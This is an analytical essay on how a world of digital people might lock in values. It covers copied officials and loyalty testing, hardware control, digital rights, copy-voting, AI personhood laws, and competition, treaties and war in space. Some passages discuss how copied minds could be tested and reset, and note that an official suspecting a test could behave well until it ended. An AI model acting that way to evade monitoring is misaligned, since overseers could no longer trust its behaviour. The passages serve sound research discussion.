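Shulman's partial answer is that someone who expects to become two copies, and cares equally about both, should want each to care about the other. The dictator could therefore try to strengthen this concern in himself before copying. He could instead copy a trusted deputy who has never expected to rule. In Bet On It's *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan predicts that people will choose robot-like humans to emulate, and thinks biological humans would then stay in charge. But a docile official may be just as willing to obey a usurper, so the dictator needs someone loyal to him in particular.

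The copies would also drift apart. After a century, each official would have lived 160 years, 100 of them since being copied. One might have spent that time running a prison and another rebuilding a city. Running them faster would save calendar time but make them harder to supervise. At 1,000 times human speed, they would live through the century in about five weeks. If the dictator stayed at normal speed and took one minute to answer a question, the official would experience a wait of almost 17 hours. Caplan warns that human-like ems would soon develop their own identity and social network, separate from the humans around them, and that this could lead to violent conflict. The same could happen between the officials and their ruler.

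If each of a thousand officials had an independent 0.1% chance of turning against the dictator in any given year, about 95 would do so within a century. The others could probably stop them if they acted alone. But the risks would not be independent, because an insult or argument that turned one copy might turn many. In an ordinary coup, a plotter risks approaching someone who will report him. A rebellious copy would have a better idea than most plotters of who might join him. The dictator would know how the copies thought when he made them, but this knowledge would become less useful as they changed.

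The dictator could look for disloyalty by copying an official, placing the copy in a staged crisis and watching what it did. Suppose 1,000 officials each face one real opportunity for betrayal a year, or 100,000 in total over the century, and the dictator wants the chance of betrayal to be below 1 in 100,000 each time. If N independent tests produce no betrayals, he can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/N, so he needs about 300,000 tests of each mind without a betrayal. Each test would have to use a different situation, since the same software given the same inputs would produce the same result. At one hour per test, testing each mind would take about 34 years of computing at normal speed.

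The table shows what this would cost if the dictator repeated the tests every year. The officials' own work comes to 100,000 person-years.

| How he manages the officials | Minds to test each year | Computing for tests over the century | Compared with the officials' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps all its memories | 1,000 | 3.4 million years | 34 times |
| 50 specialist versions, with yearly resets | 50 | 170,000 years | 1.7 times |
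| One version for every job, with yearly resets | 1 | 3,400 years | 3% |

Testing is cheap if all 1,000 officials start each year from the same saved mind, because one set of tests covers them all. This is the great advantage of Shulman's proposal, but it also shows why Hanson's objection matters, since allowing 50 kinds of specialist makes testing 50 times as expensive. The dictator could save money by giving each long-serving official only 100 tests a year, which would add about 1% to its running costs. But if an official passed all 100, that would show only that its chance of betrayal was probably below 3%.

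These are minimum costs, because fresh copies cannot show how an official will behave after eleven months in the job, so some tests would have to use copies that had already worked that long. The testers might also fail to imagine the situation that eventually caused a revolt, and an official who suspected a test could behave well until it was over. Observing the software directly might reveal disloyalty that the tests missed, but only if somebody understood simulated brains well enough to recognise it.

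Yearly resets would have their own drawbacks. If each newly reset official needed a month to learn about current cases, the government would lose about 8% of its working time, and more as the saved mind's knowledge became outdated. The dictator could update the saved version each year with one official's new knowledge, as the table assumes, but small changes in its values could then accumulate from one version to the next. Officials would also know the reset was coming, and someone who would accept forgetting an evening might rebel to avoid forgetting a year. Weekly resets would erase less memory each time but require many more handovers.

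If the copies are conscious, the tests would also be a moral disaster. Even the least demanding arrangement would create 30 million short-lived people over the century, put each through a staged crisis, and delete them. This should trouble anyone who hoped to use the same method to protect a good constitution, even if it might not trouble a dictator.

Someone would still have to run the tests and resets. If the dictator gave this work to another official, that official could certify traitors as loyal or replace the saved mind with one of his own choosing. The dictator could do it himself, but only if he kept control of the machines and his own aims did not change.

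## Who would control the computers, and what rights would digital people have?

Controlling the computers can mean controlling the virtual environment, owning the hardware that runs it, or controlling what the hardware depends on, such as land, electricity and the factories that make replacement chips. The leader in Karnofsky's story seems to have all three kinds of control, but at first different people would probably hold them.

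Suppose a virtual president rules a million digital citizens on a server in Norway owned by a private company. He has complete control over his citizens and their environment, but the company has the same control over him. Without warning him, it can pause the server, load a backup from the week before he took power, and restart the society without him. The Norwegian government could order the company to do this, send police to the building or cut off its electricity. He could not stop them unless he had robots, weapons or allies outside the simulation.

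Digital citizens' work would also protect their ruler less than human citizens' work does. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out that massacring a human population destroys a country's production. An attacker who hacks or replaces a digital population can leave the hardware intact and keep its output.

If he ran at 1,000 times human speed, a court order that took 30 days to obtain would give him what felt like about 82 years to prepare. He could instruct lawyers, mislead the company or send copies of himself to servers in other countries. But he would still have to wait for physical processes, such as concrete setting or a power station being built.

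To be safe from outsiders, he would need his own electricity, repair robots, spare parts and defences, on land nobody could take from him. Chips would probably be the hardest part. If he seized a large stock of processors but could not make more, and a tenth of those still working failed each year, only about 12% would work after 20 years. He could run his citizens more slowly or put some into storage, but a regime meant to last millions of years would have to make its own chips. That takes mines, chemical plants, precision machinery and workers or robots to run them, so he would need to control most of an industrial economy.

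A human government that already has territory, power stations and police is much closer to this position than a digital community renting space on a server, though few governments could make advanced chips on their own. An existing state that adopts the technology may therefore be more likely than a breakaway state to establish the permanent regime Karnofsky describes.

### How a digital community might become independent

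In Karnofsky's scenario, a digital community has to overpower its original government or get that government's consent. He expects digital people to eventually become the dominant political and military force because of their numbers and speed, so they might then be able to overpower a government. In the early years, owners, courts and states could do a great deal to stop them.

In the optimistic scenario of the *Digital People FAQ*, the company that owns the server may stop running people once their prepaid contracts expire, after some decades. The company could wait until then and raise its prices or refuse to renew. The residents earn wages and have bank accounts, so they could try to buy the server, if the law let them own property and the company agreed to sell.

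Courts could order the company to restore rights that a virtual government had abolished, but only if somebody brought a case. A ruler who controls the environment also controls every message that leaves it, so a resident who thought she was calling a lawyer might be talking to a simulation of one. Even a legal right to contact the outside world would give residents little protection unless outsiders could check what was happening on the server.

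Bostrom and Shulman therefore argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, including privately owned computers. To protect privacy, they suggest a digital inspector that has full access to a machine, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then erases its memory of the visit. If its source code were public, everyone could verify how it worked. Regular inspections would make it hard to set up a secret dictatorship on a rented server. But they would also require an authority with access to every such computer, and a dictator who captured that authority would have the access he needed to enforce his rule.

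Punishment might not deter the ruler's officials either. If they were copies willing to die for a shared aim, like the superorganisms Shulman described, threatening any one of them would achieve little. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might have to target the group's goals or its creators.

A government that consented to independence could set conditions, such as keeping ownership of the hardware or insisting that residents could always leave. To make the conditions last, the two sides could build what Bostrom and Shulman call a treaty bot, an AI system designed to enforce an agreement permanently. Each side would need to understand the design well enough to be sure that the other had not hidden a flaw in it. A bot that protected the right to leave could prevent the dictatorship Karnofsky describes, but it would do so by locking in that right. The same technology could enforce minority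 rights or tyranny, depending on the terms of independence.

They also give a reason to want more stability. If a society running at 1,000 times human speed had a war or revolution every 50 years by its own clock, a biological human would have to survive 1,600 of them to reach 80. But they advise against making many specific permanent choices early, especially any that could remove the wish to reverse them.

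### Rights for people who run as software

The FAQ's regulators must also tell each new digital person about his or her situation. At first, they let only adults have themselves copied. Anyone who makes a copy must guarantee it a reasonably long life, and the copy has its own rights and owes its creator nothing.

These rules would rule out many methods that might keep a society stable. A guarantee of a long life would forbid the temporary worker in Karnofsky's own sketch, the surgeon whom the hospital deletes after each shift, and Shulman's short-lived officials. It would also forbid the 30 million staged loyalty tests that a dictator with a thousand digital officials might need. A ruler who wants to stay in power permanently has a strong motive to prevent or repeal such rights, as the leader does in Karnofsky's story.

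Some rights need to work differently for digital people. If a digital person asks to stop existing, someone else could still reload a saved copy the next day. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) therefore considers a right to leave certain conditions permanently, which would prohibit reloading copies that had objected to being reloaded. It also suggests rights to own property, make contracts and sue humans, and a ban on simulating living people without their consent.

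Requiring consent would not fully protect digital workers. Bostrom and Shulman think nobody should make a digital mind work without its informed consent, if it can give it. But if employers want compliant workers, one unusually compliant person could agree to bad conditions and then make a million copies, who would probably agree too, forming an underclass of workers who had all consented. Bostrom and Shulman want rules on which minds people may create, as well as on how employers treat them.

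Giving everyone a veto can also make an environment hard to change. In the FAQ, a change to the virtual environment needs the agreement of every digital person it affects. If 1,000 people share an environment and each has an independent 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, it has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing. The environment could end up almost as fixed as a dictator would make it, even though nobody wanted that. The residents would probably need to settle shared matters by majority vote.

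Whether digital people should have the same rights as biological humans depends partly on how similar the two are. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, endorse the principles that two beings who function alike and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, regardless of what they are made of or how they came into existence. They accept that very alien minds may call for different treatment, but say this does not excuse treating brain emulations worse.

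In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start from John Rawls's view that a person is someone capable of a sense of justice and of a conception of what makes a life good. They argue that an AI system could have both capacities without being conscious. A faithful upload of an adult would presumably have them from its first day. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think artificial persons should automatically get the same rights as humans, partly because the two differ in what makes someone the same individual over time and in what each needs to keep existing.

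*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, a reply to the 2023 list, argues that parts of the list are too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if they were adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world that its basic concepts no longer fit. This objection is serious for minds that merge, split and redesign themselves, but weaker for Alice, who would wake on her mountainside still wanting, much as before, not to be tortured or killed.

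### A million copies before an election

The simplest way to stop people from winning elections by copying themselves is to give digital people no vote. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) illustrates the problem with this using Emma, an imaginary digital mind cognitively similar to an ordinary adult. She must follow laws and economic rules like everyone else, but she has no say over them and cannot own property or enter contracts of her own accord.

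Giving every copy a vote fails too. Suppose three million people are about to vote and the governing party leads by 52% to 48%. The day before the election, an opposition supporter makes a million copies of himself. The opposition now has 2.44 million votes out of 4 million, or 61%. If he deletes the copies the next day, he pays to run each for only one day, which adds up to about 2,700 years of computing at normal speed. A company could do the same with copies of a loyal employee. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Alexander and Caviola, 2026) warns that mass-produced voters might concentrate political power in this way.

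Shulman and Bostrom suggest several remedies. They test each by asking whether people would accept it if biological humans could duplicate themselves as easily as digital people could, and they think people would.

One remedy is to make the creator and all the copies share a single vote. The opposition supporter's million copies would then add no votes. But copies can lead separate lives. Thirty years later, each might have a different job and different friends but still only about a millionth of a vote. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) raises this problem for beings that can divide and merge at will. If they had to share one vote and one set of benefits, those who wanted independent lives would have to accept poverty and under-representation, or merge again, which might feel like a death sentence.

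Vote-sharing could also produce a form of lock-in. If a virtual state began with 1,000 founders and every group of copies always shared its founder's vote, the groups would keep equal power forever. A person's political weight would permanently depend on their descent, since a group of one would have as much power as a group of a million.

A second remedy is to make copying expensive. The creator might have to post a bond large enough to support the copies, similar to the long contract described in the FAQ. If the bond had to support each of the million copies for 50 years, the opposition supporter's plan would cost about 18,000 times as much as running them for one day. This would stop most people, but not the richest person in a digital economy.

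A government could instead ration copying with permits. That would directly limit the number of new voters, but whoever issued the permits could favour people likely to produce loyal voters. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest limiting the political power of illegal copies, to remove the incentive to make them. The copies would suffer for something their creator did before they existed, although they would remember deciding to do it.

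The effect of a waiting period before copies could vote, like the one human children face, would depend on whether it was measured by the copy's own clock or by the calendar. A copy running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 18 years in less than a week, so a wait measured by its own clock would hardly delay an election plot. If the law required 18 calendar years, the same copy would experience 18,000 years without a vote.

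None of these rules is obviously unworkable, and a combination of long guarantees, permits and a modest waiting period might be fair enough. But election officials would have to know how many copies existed, who made them and whether any had been altered, which only someone with access to the hardware could check. The server's owner could add voters, delete them or alter their minds, and no constitution could prevent this without independent inspectors.

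Shulman and Bostrom observe that if digital people greatly outnumbered biological humans, democratic principles would give the digital majority control over taxes, benefits and the property system, even in honest elections. They suggest protecting humans by creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement and who would design later generations to support it. This would be deliberate lock-in for a good purpose. They also ask whether it is wrong to engineer someone's preferences so precisely that consent is certain, which would trouble many people if parents did it to a child.

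### What current law says about personhood

No country has had to decide whether an upload is a person, but several American states have passed laws against AI personhood that might affect the answer. Alexander and Caviola count 12 states where legislators have introduced such bills since 2022. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted theirs between 2022 and 2024, and Tennessee followed in April 2026.

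The Tennessee law excludes AI, algorithms, software programs, hardware and machines of every kind from the word "person" in the state's code, according to the official description in FastDemocracy's *HB 849*. Read literally, it would exclude an emulated human, who runs as software, even if her intelligence was not artificial in the usual sense. Its sponsors had other concerns, and Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions AI chief executives, attempts to run chatbots for public office and deaths linked to AI companions.

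A lawyer for an upload might argue that the upload is the same human being the clinic scanned, and that the software only keeps her alive. The bill as filed would have made this argument very difficult, because it defined a natural person as a living member of the species *Homo sapiens*, according to the text on LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation. Summaries of the final law differ on how much of this language survived. The official description mentions only the word "person", while the law firm Orrick also lists "human being", "life" and "natural person".

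The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* comes even closer to describing an emulation, because its definition of "AI" covers software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", including learning or problem solving. The bill would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. A Missouri House bill would also declare them nonsentient for all purposes under state law. According to Alexander and Caviola, neither bill had become law by September 2026. In March, Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, as reported in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

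If Alice's clinic were in Tennessee, the law might treat her as dead, and her heirs could inherit the savings she had meant to spend on running her software. The digital Alice could not sign the contract with the server company herself. If the company altered or deleted her, the state's courts might treat the case as a dispute about data.

A digital community without legal personhood could perhaps still own its server through a company, if other company law did not require human directors. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 837* (2025) leaves corporations as legal persons, and Alexander and Caviola note that the laws already in force do not address whether non-persons may run a corporation. The bills in Ohio and Missouri would prevent this by also barring AI from holding corporate office.

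The Regulatory Review overstates the effect of such laws when it objects that they close the question permanently. A later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute, and a state law cannot settle what "person" means in the federal Constitution. But the digital people these laws exclude could not vote for legislators who would repeal them. The laws would also do nothing to limit a server owner's power over digital people. Legislators who deny digital people rights to keep humans in charge could therefore make it easier for one human with a server to rule a great many of them.

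### Does the scenario leave out politics?

In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), the philosopher Eric Schliesser argues that MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) makes technology the determining cause of lock-in and gives institutions no real role. The book treats AI as the key technology. Schliesser points out that opposing sides can use the same technology, and that writing made ideas last longer but also greatly increased their variety. He thinks anyone worried about rigid values should study the institutions that prevent empires and sustain cultural diversity.

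His point also applies to digital people. A ruler could copy loyal officials, but dissidents could copy a banned preacher and hide the copies on servers in ten countries. Judges could rule that an old right to life includes a right to electricity. Engineers might refuse to install an update, and the company's shareholders might sell the building. Karnofsky leaves all of this out of his story, in which the government "turns authoritarian" and its leader gets into the source code.

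Schliesser also objects to a premise in the paper by Finnveden and colleagues, which MacAskill relies on. The paper assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up an institution and give it the means to defend itself. Schliesser regards this as a utopian hope for near world peace. But the premise matters less than he suggests, because the paper uses it to show that such an institution could last, and a conqueror could impose one without agreement. Schliesser himself notes that most of MacAskill's historical examples of long-lasting values resulted from conquest.

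In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), Schliesser adds that MacAskill and his movement presume to act as humanity's legislators without its consent. He argues that people who find the resulting aims repugnant will be indignant, and that indignation leads to political resistance. Schliesser quotes a passage in which MacAskill says he aims to remove the risk of lock-in altogether. But an authority strong enough to stop every community from making its way of life permanent would meet resistance from people who wanted theirs to be permanent.

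The best reply to Schliesser is that political resistance has always depended on rulers needing other people. The meaning of a constitution changes because new judges read it differently, and a tyrant falls because soldiers refuse to shoot. Such people make courts and armies hard to control. If a ruler could replace them all with copies of one trusted mind, and reset any copy that wavered, indignation among everyone else might achieve very little.

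This reply works for a regime that already controls the environment, the hardware and the industry behind them. It is much weaker for a regime still trying to gain control, because its founders would need chip-makers, electricity companies, judges and police who were not yet copies of anyone. Each of these groups could refuse, though such groups have often gone along with dictators. Whether digital people could also refuse would depend on the rights they had by then.

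## Would competition between societies prevent lock-in?

A ruler who controlled every chip-maker, judge and police officer at home could still lose power to another society. If he banned new inventions and ideas to keep his society the same, a neighbour that allowed them might become richer and better armed, and could eventually seize his servers.

Hanson objected in 2021 that competition between societies would prevent lock-in. In Karnofsky's summary of the objection, competition also leads to a world of near-constant work. That claim comes from economics and helps explain what kind of society would win.

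### Why cheap copying drives wages down

Suppose it costs $1,000 a year to run a digital worker, and her work earns $50,000. Anyone entitled to copy her can spend $1,000 and collect $50,000, so the copies multiply. As more workers compete for the same jobs, the wage falls until another copy would barely pay for itself, at about $1,000. If every doubling of the workforce cut the wage by 20%, this would take between 17 and 18 doublings, or about 190,000 times as many workers. A digital population that doubled every month would grow that much in about a year and a half, while biological humans would need centuries.

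The copies would need computers to run on, but Karnofsky argues that digital people could do all the work of making more computers, from mining metal and generating energy to design and construction. Metal and energy would eventually become scarce, which would raise the cost of running a copy. Wages would have to rise to cover that cost, but workers would be no better off.

When wages only just cover running costs, the hardest workers displace the rest, and leisure can disappear without anyone forbidding it. Suppose two equally skilled digital people each cost $10 a day to run. Ada works 16 hours a day and Ben works 8. At $1.25 an hour, Ben earns exactly what he needs, while Ada earns $20 and can pay for a copy of herself. As her copies fill the market, the wage falls towards 62.5 cents, at which Ada and her copies break even and Ben earns $5. He can then survive only with savings, property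 or somebody's support.

A government could stop this at home by limiting copying, but it would then have fewer workers than a rival that set no limits. Suppose two societies each have enough hardware and energy for a billion people at the minimum standard of living. One permits only ten million citizens and gives each of them 100 times the minimum. The other grows to a billion citizens. If its citizens also work twice as many hours each, it has 200 times as much labour to put into weapons, or into groups of loyal copies like those Shulman described.

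The comfortable society could use the hardware that supports comfortable lives as a military reserve, switching it to run copies of its soldiers and engineers within hours of an attack. Weapons factories would take longer to build, so it would have to maintain them in peacetime.

### How long could a frozen society hold out?

A large society that stopped growing would be safe for a while. If its economy started out 1,000 times the size of a rival's, and the rival grew by 2% a year, the rival would catch up in about 350 years. At 0.1% a year, catching up would take about 6,900 years, which is still far too short for a regime meant to last millions of years.

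But the rival cannot grow forever. In an essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky calculates that another 8,200 years of growth at 2% a year would require several economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. He concludes that growth will probably either approach its limits or stop for some other reason within 10,000 years. Once everyone has discovered nearly all useful technology and claimed all available resources, a society gives up much less by freezing. A society therefore risks being outgrown mainly if it freezes early, as the one in Karnofsky's story does.

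### Takeover and selection

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 response to *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson takes "value lock-in" to mean a point after which the values that control actions stop changing. He says MacAskill mixes up two very different ways of reaching it. An immortal power with stable values might take over the world and prevent anyone from departing from those values. Or, without any takeover, competition in a stable environment could gradually make the fittest values the most common.

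Hanson thinks MacAskill's more dramatic predictions, which concern a takeover, rely too heavily on the immortality of AGI and digital people. Immortal beings can compete with one another indefinitely. He points out that people thought until recently that individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete all the time. Immortality does not keep values stable either. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change greatly, and software "consistently rots" even though it does not die.

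A lasting takeover therefore needs a power that can both keep its values stable and defeat everyone else. Hanson sees only one scenario in MacAskill's book that might produce such a power. In this scenario, often called "foom", a single AI system improves itself so quickly that it soon surpasses the combined abilities of humanity. Hanson has long doubted that this will happen.

His point about immortality is correct, but it is a weaker objection to Karnofsky and to Finnveden and colleagues, who rely on error correction, resets and supervision to keep values stable. They still have to explain how one power would defeat the others or make peace with them.

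The distinction also matters because the remedies conflict. Dividing power is the obvious protection against a takeover, but stopping selection requires somebody with enough power to limit competition. MacAskill wants humanity to spend centuries debating what a good society looks like before it does anything irreversible. He also suggests international rules to prevent any country from becoming too populous. Hanson guesses that values would converge much faster under central bodies with such powers than under competition, and says MacAskill does not consider this risk. That goes too far, since MacAskill recognizes the problem, even if recognizing it does not solve it. One of the passages Hanson quotes describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

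### Futures that nobody chooses

If no central body stops the competition, the result may be what Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. A compromise that leaves everyone partly dissatisfied does not count, because the parties chose it, and neither do markets or elections that somebody set up on purpose.

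Assadi's main historical example is farming. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming could feed more people from the same area of land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or became farmers themselves. Nobody could have decided for humanity whether to take up farming, because Stone Age people had no way to coordinate across the world.

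Ben Garfinkel, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the same example to question the common fear that AI will make humanity lose control of its future. He doubts that humanity has ever had it, since nobody decided that complex states should arise or that slavery should become common. As long as competition remains strong or societies drift substantially at random, he writes, "no generation ever really gets to choose the future". Garfinkel supervised Assadi's research, so his support for the argument is not independent of Assadi's.

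Some readers replied that culture can matter for a very long time. One pointed out that vegetarianism has been much more common in India than in China for centuries, even compared with southern China, where the climate and crops are more similar. Garfinkel agreed that such differences can last, citing Christianity in Europe and Islam in the Middle East, but he thinks technology and economic change matter more over longer periods. He guesses that without them, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed from that of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it actually did. This intuition would be hard to test, but if it is right, the end of technological progress would remove a major source of social change, even while societies kept competing.

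Assadi describes two ways competition could have permanent effects. It might settle into a pattern in which the same practices stay advantageous indefinitely. It might also change what people value, so that anyone who later stopped the competition would already have the values it had produced. He thinks this could happen quickly to digital minds, because they would be easy to copy and modify. They might evolve to concentrate better, to enjoy work more or to be more afraid of doing it badly. In an extreme case suggested by Bostrom, they might lose consciousness if it gave them no economic advantage. Assadi leaves open how good or bad such a future would be, and notes that Hanson, Caplan and the *Book Review* disagree about life in a world of ems.

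Rich countries today seem able to ignore competitive pressure. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and would spare them the economic costs of pollution. Assadi offers two reasons why this freedom might be temporary. First, if there is a limit to how much wealth people can get from a fixed stock of resources, a growing population could eventually bring everyone back to subsistence. Second, technology currently changes so fast that practices suited to one period are often out of date in the next. Once technology stabilized, the most competitive ways of life would have time to become dominant. A way of life that grew only 1% a year faster than its rivals would go from 0.1% to 99.9% of the population in about 1,400 years.

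In Assadi's view, three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. If competition would certainly win without any of them, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination | no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage | neither of the others).

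Assadi gives no numbers. Someone who put the three probabilities at 60%, 60% and 50% would have to accept at least an 18% chance of an evolutionary future, or about 14% if there were a 20% chance that extinction or an AI takeover came first. Without such a catastrophe, the chance would fall below 1% only if the three probabilities averaged about 22% or less. The calculation assumes that rivalry between societies would determine what they become, but that rivalry might remain too weak or too changeable to do so.

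Karnofsky's three replies to Hanson closely match Assadi's three conditions. He suggests that the first developer of advanced AI might gain enough power to rule everyone, that the major powers might agree to divide up the galaxy, or that settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack. Any of these could free people from competition enough to choose their future, but it would also give a government the chance to lock that future in.

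### A decisive lead for the first developer

Karnofsky argues that developing PASTA a few months before anyone else could amount to a lead of several centuries in science and technology. The size of the lead would depend on how quickly the leader can grow. The table assumes that two countries start with equal economies, and that the follower doesn't grow until it gets the technology and then grows as fast as the leader.

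| Time the economy takes to double | Leader's size after a three-month head start | Leader's size after a one-year head start |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years (about 3% a year) | 1.01 times the follower's | 1.03 times |
| 2 years | 1.09 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 16 times |
| 2 weeks | 90 times | 67 million times |

The two-week figure comes from Hanson's 2000 paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. He treated economic history as a series of periods, with the economy growing much faster in each than in the last, and found that another such jump could cut the doubling time to about two weeks or less. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky calls this a reasonable best guess but says there is no strong reason to expect the pattern to continue. Hanson's estimate is one of the best arguments that a short lead could be decisive, though he doubts that anyone will take over the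 world.

The lead would also be temporary. Hanson considered a growth period of twenty doublings, more than in any period so far, which would multiply the economy about a million times. With a doubling every two weeks, it would last 40 weeks. The leader would then approach the limits of growth and slow down, while the follower kept growing and caught up a few months later. A leader that wanted to rule permanently would have to disarm its rivals before they caught up.

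Historical precedent gives some support for a takeover, but less than Assadi suggests. He notes that the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% today to, say, 95%. That means Britain's economy grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world. The same growth would take a country from 15% to about 76%. To reach 95%, its economy would have to grow about 108-fold relative to the rest of the world. With a two-week doubling time, that would take only about 14 weeks if other economies didn't grow.

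Even a coalition with 95% of the world economy might not be able to conquer the rest. Assadi points out that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its influence, because it has nuclear weapons and enough artillery to devastate Seoul. A coalition with the other 5% could deter the larger one in the same way. If the larger coalition learned to block nuclear missiles, however, it might win with a much smaller economic advantage.

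Rivals could also shorten the lead by stealing the technology. If digital researchers were doing the work, a spy who copied one would give his country as many researchers as it had hardware to run. A rival that expected to fall hopelessly behind might attack early instead. Several countries might accelerate at nearly the same time, which would leave the balance of power much as it was.

A world government might form without such a race. Assadi thinks national elites could gradually hand over power to international bodies, or a new ideology could unexpectedly unite much of the world. Someone in 600 AD who wondered whether one state would rule the whole Middle East and North Africa would probably have thought of the Persian and Byzantine empires, and would have missed the rise of Islam.

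A power without rivals could freeze a society more easily. In a passage Assadi quotes, Caplan writes that a global totalitarian government "could economically and scientifically stagnate without falling behind". But Hanson suspects that a world government would decay without competition, as firms, legal systems and old software often do. If it broke apart, the successor states would start competing again. Assadi notes that even a world government that lasted a million years would have ruled for a tiny part of the time life on Earth has left. Finnveden and colleagues would also consider that too short to count as lock-in.

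### Dividing the galaxy by agreement

Karnofsky suggests that the major powers, fearing that one of them might gain a decisive lead, could agree beforehand to divide up the galaxy. They would commit themselves, perhaps enforceably, never to enter each other's territory. Each could then freeze its own part or leave it free to change.

Both sides would have reason to want such a deal, because war destroys things that either could have used. Drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, Assadi explains why rational governments may fight anyway. They may have different information about who would win and be unable to share it safely. For example, a country that proved its nuclear submarines could survive an attack might reveal how to find them. Governments may also be unable to make binding promises. Suppose two powers agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and they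 divide the disputed territory 60 to 40 instead of fighting. The larger share makes the stronger power even stronger, and nothing stops it from demanding more next year.

Groups sometimes solve such problems without a government. Assadi describes how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences in the 1970s, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves. But they could easily see who was in the wrong place, and one day's cheating could not ruin anybody. A power that broke an agreement about the galaxy might gain so much that the others could never punish it.

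The treaty bots that Bostrom and Shulman propose could enforce an agreement, but a 2015 programming contest suggests that hidden flaws in them may be hard to rule out. Contestants had to write nuclear inspection software that looked honest to expert readers but wrongly accepted fake warheads. The winning program subtly changed how much data it analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead.

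Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid this problem by showing one another their code. Assadi replies that if future systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may reveal little more about their intentions than a brain does. The same would be true of early digital people, since nobody needs to understand a brain to copy it. A digital ruler could instead lend her rivals a copy of herself to question, but the copy would know all her secrets.

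Whether competing powers go to war also depends on their appetite for risk. Suppose two powers are each sure of half the galaxy if they stay at peace, while a war would leave the winner with all of it and the loser with a millionth. A power that values resources in direct proportion to their amount would fight if it thought its chance of winning was better than 50%. A power that values each doubling of its resources equally would need a chance of about 95%. Assadi notes that people today generally get much less from extra wealth as they become richer, which favours peace, but warns that decision-makers' psychology could change. A long period of competition might well make war more likely by favouring those who always want more.

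Distance makes punishment slow. If settlers 1,000 light-years away broke the treaty, the injured power would not learn of it for 1,000 years. Ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would then need another 10,000 years to reach them. The treaty would work better if every expedition carried enforcement systems that both sides had approved, but the powers would have to agree on these systems before the first expeditions left. This gives some support to Karnofsky's claim that decisions made this century could have very long-lasting effects.

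Such an agreement would itself be a form of lock-in, because the borders would be permanent even if everything inside them changed. It would also bind only its signatories. Assadi credits Finnveden with observing that the same problems would come up again whenever civilisations from different planets met.

### Defence in space

Karnofsky's remaining suggestion is that settlements in space might be so much easier to defend than to attack that nobody would attack them. A society could then stay unchanged even if its rivals outgrew it. Assadi's closest historical precedent is the Andaman Islands, where distance may have protected hunter-gatherers from farming societies for thousands of years. That protection lasted only until other people had good enough ships, though some of the islanders still live by hunting and gathering. A society relying on distance would need to be confident that nobody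 elsewhere would develop the technology to overcome it.

Hanson's post *An Alien War Nightmare* (2022), reprinted in *Our Future*, considers how war in space might work. It is about alien civilisations that expand at about half the speed of light and have nearly reached the limits of technology, but much of its reasoning would also apply to rival human settlements. A civilisation can expand efficiently by sending out tiny seeds that grow by using whatever they find, but it has no similarly efficient way to move an army. Hanson guesses that moving military resources faster than about 2% of the speed of light could consume an extreme amount of energy, unless the sender could recover that energy when they arrived. Whoever had more resources near the fighting would therefore usually win.

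At 2% of the speed of light, each kilogram of equipment carries about as much energy as 4,000 tonnes of TNT. At half the speed of light, the figure is about 3 million tonnes. An invader has to supply this energy and then slow the equipment down, while a defender can spend centuries building weapons from local materials.

An attacker who only wants to destroy the settlement does not need to slow anything down, and even a small object that hits at full speed carries enough energy to be a powerful weapon. Hanson argues that such long-distance weapons work only against targets whose position the attacker can predict years in advance, so civilisations would keep important resources moving unpredictably and away from stars that an enemy might cause to explode. A frozen society would therefore need to keep moving its computers and watching for attacks, rather than leave them in orbit around a star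 for a billion years. This work takes caretakers, whose values might drift.

Fear of attack could also change a society that is never attacked. In Hanson's nightmare scenario, civilisations must decide how much to spend on defence long before they know anything about their neighbours. Many might set up strong central governments that tax the interior heavily and send the resources to the border. Most of those resources could be wasted if two well-prepared civilisations met. The scenario requires several conditions at once, including cheap, fast transport of military resources and only a modest advantage for defence.

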